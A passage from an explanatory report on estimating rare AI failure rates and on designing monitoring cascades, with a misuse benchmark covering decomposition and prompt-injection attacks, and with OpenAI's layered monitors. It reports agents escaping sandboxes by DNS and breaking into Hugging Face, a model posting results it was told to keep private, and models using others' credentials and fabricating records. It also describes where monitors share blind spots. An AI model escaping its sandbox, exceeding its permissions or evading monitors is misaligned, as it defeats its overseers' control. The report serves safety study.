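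The researchers tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their broader test of the worst query, which included smaller test sets, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in the broader test was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must often have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

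Underestimating risk gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the highest ten. For the share of queries above a given danger level, which is closer to a base rate, the method's typical error was a factor of about six, while the baseline was wrong by a factor of several thousand.

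These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all long superseded. A later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less encouraging. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though they extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

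Their explanation is that a deployment can contain a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. This is a serious problem for mode D because people trying to build a mass-casualty weapon are such a rare kind of user.

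To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its worst scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three and changed the model little. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

### Making failures more common in tests

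Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the failure happen more often than it naturally would and then correct the estimate for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, and sample answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

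With 500 samples, researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would find an average of 0.05 cases in 500 attempts. Testing each request only once can also be misleading. In the researchers' brute-force runs, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it had 10,000 attempts per request.

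Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure for a known request, but the developer still has to know how often people make that request and how they phrase it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several powers of ten. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

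*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only the model's answers. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of variations on those pass a second, and 20% of variations on those pass a third, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers and needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they used an artificial procedure to generate the prompts, and they caution that the probabilities are for comparing models and don't estimate rates in real use. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, as answer length does. An agent breaking into a system may show no intermediate level of severity until it is already inside.

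In the most ambitious proposal, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests calculating the probability of failure from the network's structure instead of searching for failures. If a catastrophic answer needed 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active one time in 100, the estimate would be one in 10^40. This assumes that the features are independent, and if they tend to be active together, the true probability could be vastly higher. At the time of writing, the centre's experiments had not outperformed importance sampling.

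OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which change a task repeatedly until the model misbehaves. According to OpenAI, the auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating lost records. Such findings show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, since the auditors choose situations where the model is likely to misbehave.

### Learning from lesser accidents

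Nuclear regulators need to estimate how often reactor cores will melt without waiting for meltdowns to happen, so they study precursors, which are lesser events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme for this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, analysts rank events at nuclear plants by the chance that they would have ended in core damage.

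*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 event reports for 2024, of which staff screened out 141 and analysed 24. An event is classed as a precursor if the chance of core damage, or the increase in that chance, is at least one in a million (Reyes, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*). The NRC calls a precursor significant if that figure is at least one in 1,000.

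In August 2020, a violent windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid. Operators took about 25 hours to restore outside power to the plant's safety equipment. The emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, so an ordinary count of accidents would not include the event.

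In the precursor analysis, NRC analysts set the probability of the loss of power to 1, because it had occurred, and asked what else would have had to go wrong to damage the core. They put the total probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, just short of the threshold for a significant precursor. In the most likely path, both emergency diesel generators fail, two backup cooling systems fail as well, and the operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. The NRC attributes about 35% of the total risk to this path, which gives it a probability of about 2.8 in 10,000.

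Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, estimated a 3 in a million chance of core damage from a faulty relief valve at the South Texas plant in October 2024. An incident log would count the valve fault and the storm as one event each, although the storm was over 250 times more likely to lead to core damage.

The invented developer could estimate the rate of mode C in the same way. Suppose that its agents reach the internet without permission twice a week, and that one in 20 of these escapes would lead to a break-in. The rate of break-ins is then 2 × 1/20, or 0.1 a week, which matches the table. A year of records would contain about 104 escapes, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%. An analyst could have applied this method to the agent that OpenAI saw on the internet in late May, taking the escape as given and asking what could still keep the agent out of somebody else's servers.

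The one-in-20 figure is much harder to estimate. Nuclear analysts have long records of how often diesel generators and valves fail, while an AI developer's sandboxes and monitors may change with every release. Safeguards can also fail together. If a sandbox fails one time in 100 and a monitor misses one escape in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected escape in 10,000. But if the developer has switched the monitor off because it trusts the sandbox, the real rate is one in 100. OpenAI had made much the same choice before the Hugging Face break-in. Precursors help only when they share a causal path with the catastrophe, and many common failures may not.

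### Asking experts

When there are no cases and few precursors, estimates have to rely on judgement, and structured expert judgement makes this more disciplined. Each expert privately gives a low, middle and high estimate, explains the reasoning, and often revises the numbers after seeing what the others wrote. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. The estimates of experts who do well on these questions get more weight.

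The test questions are useful because experts tend to be overconfident. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should miss about two, and experts commonly miss many more. Weighting experts by their test performance often improves the combined estimate, at least on questions like those in the test. The invented developer could ask its staff to predict next month's cases of A and B, then check whose ranges contain the actual counts. But skill at predicting a failure that happens 50 times a week may not carry over to one that happens once in 190 years, and nobody will be able to score the answers on D.

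How the developer combines the answers also matters a lot. Suppose three experts estimate D's rate at one in a billion, one in 10 billion and one in 100 billion. The median and the geometric mean are both one in 10 billion, but the ordinary average is 3.7 in 10 billion because the highest estimate makes up most of the sum. If the developer finds the three estimates equally plausible, the ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected loss, which rises in proportion to the rate. D's expected loss would then be 37,000 units a week instead of 10,000, which would affect the budget.

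### Estimates for the four failure modes

No single method works for all four modes. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, and it assumes that people recognise the failure when they see it.

| Failure mode | Cases expected in a year of random review | Best available method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreporting finished work | 130 | Counting | Under 20% |
| B: destroying a user's data | 1.3 | Simulation, or counting a monitor's confirmed alarms and correcting for its recall | A factor of 2 to 5 |
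| C: breaking into an outside system | 0.0026 | Precursors | Up to a factor of 10 |
| D: real help towards a mass-casualty weapon | 0.0000026 | Expert judgement, with tests of the safeguards | A factor of 10 or more |

The developer can make D easier to estimate by breaking it into steps. Suppose one session in 10 million comes from someone seriously seeking help with such a weapon, the safeguards fail in one of 100 such sessions, and one in ten of the resulting answers is correct and provides real help. Multiplying these gives one in 10 billion sessions. The developer can test the second step with staged requests and have specialists assess the third. The first is mostly guesswork, since people with such plans try to hide them.

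Modest errors in the steps compound. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of four, and the errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about 11. If all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, it is a factor of 64. The steps themselves are probably not independent. A person with the skill to get around the safeguards is also more likely to ask the right questions and use the answers, so multiplying the averages will tend to make D look rarer than it is.

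## Detecting rare failures without being swamped by false alarms

The base rate of a failure also determines how many of a monitor's alarms are real. For mode C (breaking into an outside system), harmless sessions outnumber real cases by ten million to one. Even if the monitor flags only a tiny share of the harmless sessions, the false alarms can fill the reviewers' week.

### From base rate to precision

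Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The monitor correctly flags a share *b* × *r* of all sessions and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is therefore:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability based on evidence. For the monitor in the first section, it gives (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8%, as before.

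Now suppose the hypothetical developer builds a much better monitor for each of its four failure modes, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Failure mode | Real alarms a week | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreporting finished work | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| B: destroying a user's data | 45 | 1,000 | 1 in 23 |
| C: breaking into an outside system | 0.09 | 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
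| D: real help towards a mass-casualty weapon | 0.00009 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 million |

The monitor for mode C raises about 1,000 false alarms a week, twice what the staff can review, and one real alarm about every 11 weeks. If the staff read a random half of the alarms, they would find only 45% of the break-ins. For mode A, by contrast, most alarms are real, but there are still far too many to read.

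Better recall would hardly help with C. Catching every break-in would only raise precision from one in 11,000 to one in 10,000, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it tenfold. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 9 in 100 million. To be confident that the monitor was that good, the developer would have to test it on about 33 million harmless sessions (by the rule of three) without a false alarm.

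### Adding a second stage

The usual remedy is a second, more careful monitor that examines only what the first one flags. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. Each week, the false alarms fall from 1,000 to 10 and the real cases flagged fall from 0.09 to 0.081, so about one in 125 of the alarms people read is real. Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so in an average year the staff would see about four of the five break-ins.

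This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so the second stage is no more likely to misclassify a session that the first misclassified than any other session. The assumption matters if the developer tested the second stage on ordinary sessions instead of on sessions the first stage flagged.

Suppose both monitors miss the same 10% of break-ins, perhaps because they read only what the agent writes and some agents write nothing suspicious. The second stage then loses none of the cases the first caught, so overall recall is 90%, higher than with independent errors. (If the two never missed the same case, recall would be 80%.) But the second monitor is useless as a backup. If the developer ran both monitors on everything and investigated whatever either one flagged, independent errors would leave only 1% of break-ins undetected. With shared errors, 10% would still go undetected,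 and adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help.

Shared false alarms do more damage to a two-stage system. A second-stage monitor that flags 1% of ordinary harmless sessions would flag 10,000 of the developer's million. If the first stage's 1,000 false alarms all fall within those 10,000, the second stage removes none of them. This overlap is quite plausible, because an authorised security test can resemble a break-in closely enough to trigger both monitors. The developer should therefore test the second stage on sessions that the first stage has flagged.

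A third stage with the same rates as the second would leave one false alarm every ten weeks and raise precision to about 42%. But recall would fall to 73%, and the additional missed break-ins would add an average of about 400 units of loss a week. The developer would free up only ten of its 500 reviews.

### OpenAI's layers

By October 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models with a cascade of this kind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four automated layers followed by human review.

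| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Anything possibly concerning, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or cheating on an evaluation |
| 2: investigating agent | The wider history of the case, including the purpose of the test | Cases that may need intervention |
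| 3: automated investigation | The transcript beside network logs, system records and past incidents | Cases that need a person |

The probes are small classifiers that OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, even if many of their alarms are false. This is sensible for a first layer because later layers never receive most of what it clears. The investigating agent can reconstruct events and run code in an isolated environment. One version of the agent looks for security incidents, such as an escape from a sandbox, and another looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

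Each layer uses more computing power per case than the one before, but OpenAI's overhead figure of roughly 20% covers the whole system. To illustrate how layering reduces overhead, suppose a probe adds 1% to the computing power a session uses and a model-based reviewer adds 50%. Running the reviewer on every session adds 50%. If the probe runs on every session and sends one in ten to the reviewer, the two together add 6% on average.

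Deep investigation takes far more computing capacity, so no developer could do it for every session. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity to study the Hugging Face incident. Their limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute.

Traffic from the reinforcement learning runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and from the internal use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the model-based reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Skipping a layer uses more computing power but removes one point where a real case could be missed. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot between those checks, and OpenAI is moving towards checking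 at least every 30 minutes.

Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. For other work, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on, and some critical alerts pause the activity automatically.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them, but its monitors serve this purpose less well if they share blind spots. The model-based reviewer and the investigating agent both rely on the monitored agent's transcript, including its written reasoning. OpenAI's earlier research found that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). To avoid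 teaching concealment, OpenAI doesn't change a model's training reward when a monitor flags its behaviour.

Network logs are better evidence here because the agent doesn't write them to explain itself. But they are used only at layer 3, on cases that earlier layers have passed on. They can help confirm or rule out an alert, but they can't recover a case that the reviewer has already dismissed. For traffic that skips the probes, detection in this cascade therefore depends first on a model reading a transcript. OpenAI also has separate security tools on its network, one of which raised the alert in June.

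In one live incident in September, a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment by using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to OpenAI. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. A replay of the Hugging Face incident also produced an early alert. But OpenAI's description gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's recall or precision as they can for the invented developer.

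Most outside use also lacks the human review stage. OpenAI monitors some customers' use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This helps when an agent has gone wrong without its user's knowledge, but it would do little about mode D, where the user is seeking a weapon. A developer therefore needs a separate way to handle misuse.

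As of mid-July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a cheaper method. It reviewed transcripts of internal use afterwards, with monitors built on weaker models than the ones they checked, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. This suggests that the choice of model matters, although OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

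### Setting the threshold by review capacity

Most monitors give each session a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms.

A developer should set the threshold according to how many alarms people can read. If they can read *K* alarms for every *N* sessions, and real failures are rare, the false-positive rate can be at most about *K*/*N*. For the invented developer, the limit is 500 in a million, or 0.05%, across all its monitors combined. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue for the same approach in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. A developer can set the threshold using harmless sessions alone, without knowing how common misuse is.

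Aiming for a certain precision instead would work badly for C. If managers required half of all alarms to be real, the threshold might have to be so high that the monitor caught almost nothing. The two-stage monitor uses too few reviews, only 10 of the 500. If the developer could spare 100 reviews a week for C, it could lower the thresholds until about 100 alarms arrived each week, and it would probably catch more break-ins.

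Test results can hide all this. On a test set in which half the sessions are failures, the first-stage monitor for C would have a precision of 99.9%. Its F1 score, a common summary measure, would be 0.95 out of 1. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*)

On the developer's real traffic, the same monitor has an F1 of about 0.0002. Its recall and false-positive rate are the same as in the test, but failures are five million times rarer.

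Test sets still need plenty of failures, because otherwise they can't measure recall. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items from real use, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, a miss changes it by 2.5 points. The tester then has to reweight the results to match real use. For a monitor, that means measuring recall on the failures and the false-positive rate on the harmless sessions, then putting both into Bayes' rule with the real base rate.

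### What a misuse benchmark found

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts in which AI agents carry out tasks with tools. It covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In one example, the agent looks up a company's staff portal, drafts an email about security, sends it to employees, and ends up stealing their passwords. In a prompt injection attack, something the agent reads, such as an email, contains a hidden harmful instruction, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user.

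The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. They also checked whether the first alarm was timely, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that carried out the overall goal. The table gives results for four monitors built on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: timely | Injection: caught | Injection: timely |
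|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; rates the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; rates the overall intent | 96% | 17% | Over budget | Over budget |
| Whole conversation; rates the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quoted extracts from the conversation; scores the extracts | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that rated overall intent caught the most decomposition attacks but was close to useless on injections. In the harmless injection runs, the agent reads the malicious instruction and ignores it, so the suspicious text appears in harmless and harmful runs alike. A randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless run only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When the monitor instead rated what the agent did, that figure rose to 98.5%, and performance on decomposition attacks was almost unchanged. An AI developer should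 probably have its monitors rate actions too, particularly for mode C, where the harm lies in the agent's actions.

The low timeliness scores are less bad than they look, because almost all the untimely alarms on decomposition attacks came too early, often while the agent was preparing for the harmful step. The researchers examined 21 early alarms, and only one had nothing harmful before it. Allowing alarms up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. For a developer worried about break-ins, an early alarm with some basis is much better than a late one, though it interrupts more work. But the timeliness scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. Choosing them on separate data lowered the decomposition scores by about 12 points on average.

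Refusals caused many false alarms. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the decomposition runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models. The team counts these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. For mode D, though, a refused request for weapons help may be worth investigating, because the person could reword it and try again.

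Some monitors couldn't meet the 10% limit at any threshold. The monitors in the table score each step from 1 to 10. If 20% of harmless runs reach the top score, every threshold that raises any alarms will flag at least those runs. The researchers call this the saturation floor. On injection attacks, the floor was 63% for the monitor that rated overall intent and 86% for another that judged the content of messages. The invented developer's limit is much tighter. If only one harmless session in 1,000 scores 10, reviewing those sessions alone will take twice the time its reviewers have. The developer would need a finer scale, a better monitor or a second stage.

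Even a 10% false-positive rate would give the developer 100,000 false alarms a week, 200 times what it can review. The benchmark's best monitors could therefore serve as an early layer if later layers removed at least 99.5% of the false alarms. The benchmark is also too small to show whether a monitor could work alone. It scored decomposition monitors on about 525 harmless runs. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, the rule of three would only put its false-positive rate below 0.57%, which could still mean up to 5,700 false alarms a week.

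Reading the whole conversation also takes more compute. Over 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything at each message processes about 50 times as much text as one that reads each message once. Small models can reduce the compute needed, but how well they perform depends on the threat. On decomposition attacks, monitors that read the whole conversation still separated harmful from harmless runs well with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the version that rated actions was much weaker with 2 billion parameters than with 27 billion.

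All of these transcripts are synthetic, with one Gemma model writing both the agents' messages and the tools' replies. None includes an attacker who knows about the monitor and tries to evade it, so recall against such an attacker could be much lower.

### BioWatch

BioWatch is a well-documented example from public health of an alarm for a very rare catastrophe. The US Department of Homeland Security launched this network of air samplers in 2003, and it grew to cover more than 30 cities. It is meant to detect a biological attack before people fall ill, when treatment for diseases such as anthrax works best.

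BioWatch is also a cascade. Staff collect the samplers' filters, usually once a day, and a laboratory tests them for DNA from a few dangerous microbes. If a sample reacts, the laboratory runs further DNA tests. If those are positive, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result". Officials then confer, take more samples and look for unusual illness in hospitals. The laboratory result comes 12 to 36 hours after a release.

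The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed BioWatch in *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements Until System Capabilities Are Established* (2015). From 2003 to 2014 the system produced 149 actionable results, and none came from an attack. Many involved the bacterium that causes tularemia or its close relatives, which live naturally in the environment. In September 2005, for example, samplers around the National Mall in Washington detected traces of the bacterium after a weekend of large crowds, but health officials found no related illness.

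The Los Angeles Times called these false alarms in a 2012 investigation. Alexander Garza, then the department's chief medical officer, replied that BioWatch had performed more than 7 million tests without a single false positive. The department's view was that the laboratories had correctly detected DNA that was present. That may be a fair defence of the laboratory test, but the system exists to detect attacks, and by that measure all 149 were false alarms. An AI monitor can fail in the same way when it correctly reports that an agent scanned a network, but the scan was part of the agent's job.

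Even if all 149 count as errors, the false-positive rate was below one in 47,000 tests, far lower than the hypothetical monitor's one in 1,000. Precision was still zero because there were no attacks to find.

The workload was manageable, at about one alarm a month nationwide, or one every two or three years for an average city. Trust was a bigger problem. The Los Angeles Times found that officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch result. Given BioWatch's record, they were right not to, but if officials wait for patients to appear in hospitals before acting, the samplers no longer provide early warning.

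GAO's main criticism was about recall. The department had tested parts of the system but had never set technical requirements for what the system should detect, so it couldn't say how large an attack would have to be for BioWatch to detect it. A National Academies committee had already called for better testing and closer work with local health departments in 2011. The department spent years on an automated replacement that would have delivered results within hours, but cancelled it in 2014. Faster results would have been useful in an attack, but officials would still have had to decide whether to believe them.

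### When a mostly false alarm is worth having

An alarm is worth following up if the harm that the follow-up can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

precision × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of follow-up

Suppose a timely response averts half the loss. Each alarm from the two-stage monitor for mode C is then worth about 200 units on average, although only one in 125 is real. If a two-stage monitor for mode D had the same error rates, only about one alarm in 123,000 would be real, and staff would wait about 240 years on average for a real one. Each alarm would still be worth about 400 units on average. An alarm for misreported work (mode A) is worth at most one unit, even if it is certain to be real.

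These values depend on the base rate, and the base rate for D is little more than a guess. If it were ten times lower, an alarm for D would be worth about 40 units, which would still justify a check that takes a reviewer a few minutes. The values also depend on recall, so a monitor that can't detect the failure has no value, however quickly reviewers can check its alarms. GAO raised this concern about BioWatch.

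Following up on alarms can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A city can check its hospitals and take more air samples on weak evidence, but giving antibiotics to a million people requires much stronger evidence. An AI developer can read a transcript even if only one alarm in 125 is real, and perhaps pause an internal agent, but it should have more evidence before locking a customer out. The less disruptive steps are useful partly because their results raise or lower the estimated probability of a real failure before anyone has to decide on the more disruptive ones.

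Pausing an internal test is usually one of the less disruptive steps. When OpenAI's staff traced the June 27 alert to the agents, pausing the test until someone could explain how they had got out would probably have delayed an evaluation somewhat.

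## Choosing which AI activity to inspect

A developer can also improve its odds of catching a failure by choosing which activity to inspect. An agent can't break into another system without some way to reach it, so a session with working passwords and a network connection deserves more scrutiny for mode C (breaking into an outside system) than one spent proofreading an essay. Animal-health agencies call this risk-based surveillance. They focus inspections where they are most likely to find a threat or where one would do the most harm.

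*Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* (Stärk, Regula et al., 2006) explains that targeting risky groups should raise both recall and precision for the same budget, provided the agency is right about which groups are risky. The agency has to learn which ones are from ordinary surveys, because targeted testing alone can't show this.

### Points for testing cattle

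Until 2023, the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) ran a points scheme for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that can also infect people. To have its low risk officially recognised, a country had to earn a set number of points by testing cattle. The table gives the points per animal for cattle aged two and over, from WOAH's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (2022).

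| Age in years | Routine slaughter | Fallen stock | Casualty slaughter | Clinical suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 260 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 750 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 220 |
| Over 9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 45 |

Clinical suspects are cattle whose behaviour or movement suggests BSE. Casualty slaughter covers animals that can't walk or need emergency slaughter, and fallen stock are animals that die or are killed on the farm or in transit. One clinical suspect aged four to seven counted the same as 3,750 healthy animals of that age.

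WOAH took the values from a statistical model whose inputs included the age at which infected cattle fall ill, the group in which they end up, and how early a test can detect the disease before signs appear. BSE incubates for years, and most infected cattle die before any test would find it, so a negative result from a healthy animal is weak evidence that the disease is absent. The middle age group has the highest values because signs of the classical form usually appear at five or six years old.

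A large country needed 300,000 points to show, with 95% confidence, that it would have detected BSE if one adult animal per 100,000 had it. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 perfect tests on randomly chosen cattle, so a point is worth roughly one such test. A country could in principle reach that total by testing 400 clinical suspects aged four to seven, or 1.5 million healthy animals of the same age. It had up to seven years to collect the points, and it was supposed to sample at least three of the four groups of cattle.

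WOAH dropped the scheme in May 2023. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) quote its expert group's reasons in *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions*. Testing was expensive, and countries with few cattle struggled to reach their targets. The categories were based on European farms, where people see their animals every day. On open range, the same sick cow could count as a clinical suspect, a casualty or fallen stock, depending on when somebody first noticed her. Some countries also reported more clinical suspects than seemed justified, which is unsurprising when a single animal could earn 750 points. An AI developer that set its teams a quota of "high-risk" reviews could expect them to overuse that label too.

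WOAH now asks countries to test cattle with signs of BSE and sets no numerical target. It relies mainly on an assessment of how each country keeps the disease out of its herds and feed.

For the European Food Safety Authority, Nielsen and colleagues checked how this rule would have handled the 55 cases that the EU and the UK had found since 2015. Six experts read the clinical records and agreed that the rule would have selected three of the animals and missed 28. They couldn't agree on the other 24. In the previous ten years, no EU country had reported any of its cases as a clinical suspect, the group worth 750 points an animal. A high-risk group is only useful for finding cases if somebody recognises the animals that belong to it.

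The team recommended that the EU keep testing fallen stock, perhaps along with emergency slaughter, and raise the minimum testing age, which is 48 months in most countries, to 60 or 72. With the higher limit, the EU would run about half as many tests and still find 89% to 97% of the cases it would otherwise expect to find.

### Targeting mode C

Suppose that 1% of the hypothetical developer's sessions, or 10,000 a week, have live credentials and network access, and that half of mode C's cases occur in them. These sessions then contain 0.05 cases a week, or one per 200,000 sessions. The other 990,000 sessions also contain 0.05 cases a week, or one per 19.8 million sessions. Reviewing one of the 10,000 sessions is therefore 99 times as likely to find a break-in as reviewing one of the others.

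Compared with random reviews of all traffic, the gain is the group's share of cases divided by its share of sessions:

gain = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

If the developer spends all 500 weekly reviews on this group, its chance of seeing at least one case in a year rises from about 0.3% to about 12%. The average wait for the first case falls from nearly 400 years to about eight. That is still too unreliable for stopping a break-in, so the developer still has to rely mainly on automated screening.

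Targeting helps more when the developer combines it with a monitor. The first-stage monitor for C raised about 1,000 false alarms a week. If its false alarm rate is the same everywhere, only ten of those come from the small group, where about one alarm in 220 is real, compared with one in 22,000 elsewhere. By reading every alarm from the small group, the staff would catch 45% of all break-ins. They would have to review 500 randomly chosen alarms to catch as many. The reduction in reviews would probably be smaller in practice, because system administrators and security testers also work in sessions like these and would set off more false alarms. But even with ten times as many false alarms in the small group, the staff would have only about 100 alarms to read.

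All of this depends on the group containing half the cases. If it contains 5%, the gain is a factor of five. If it contains none, the developer wastes all 500 reviews, finds no failures, and feels safer than it is. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it trusted its isolated tests before the Hugging Face break-in. A developer should probably rank sessions by what an agent could reach if one safeguard failed, which would have put those tests near the top.

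The developer also has to decide how long a clean result counts. WOAH counted points for seven years, because 95% of infected cattle that fall ill do so within that time. An AI model may change every few weeks, and reviews of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

### OpenAI's coverage by stage

OpenAI varies its protection across three stages of a model's life, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

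| Stage | What models can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Trained-in good behaviour, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' computers and services | Trained-in good behaviour and system-level controls |

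During research, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it restricts what the model can access. Virtual machines separate each workload from the computer it runs on, and another barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape these barriers. Once employees start using a model for real work, it has far more access, and OpenAI watches especially for attempts to bypass security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

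OpenAI monitors its most capable models most strictly. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting where the model runs with tools. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Access also matters. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some advanced workloads that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

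Several risks support giving internal use so much attention. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Staff also work with versions that have no safeguards, which a malicious insider could misuse. And because models now write much of the code for their successors, a model could sabotage research by falsifying a few numbers, without doing anything that looks like an attack.

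As of July, Anthropic reviewed internal use after the fact. That may be fast enough to catch a model that fudges research results over several weeks, but it would be too slow for a break-in that takes less than a day.

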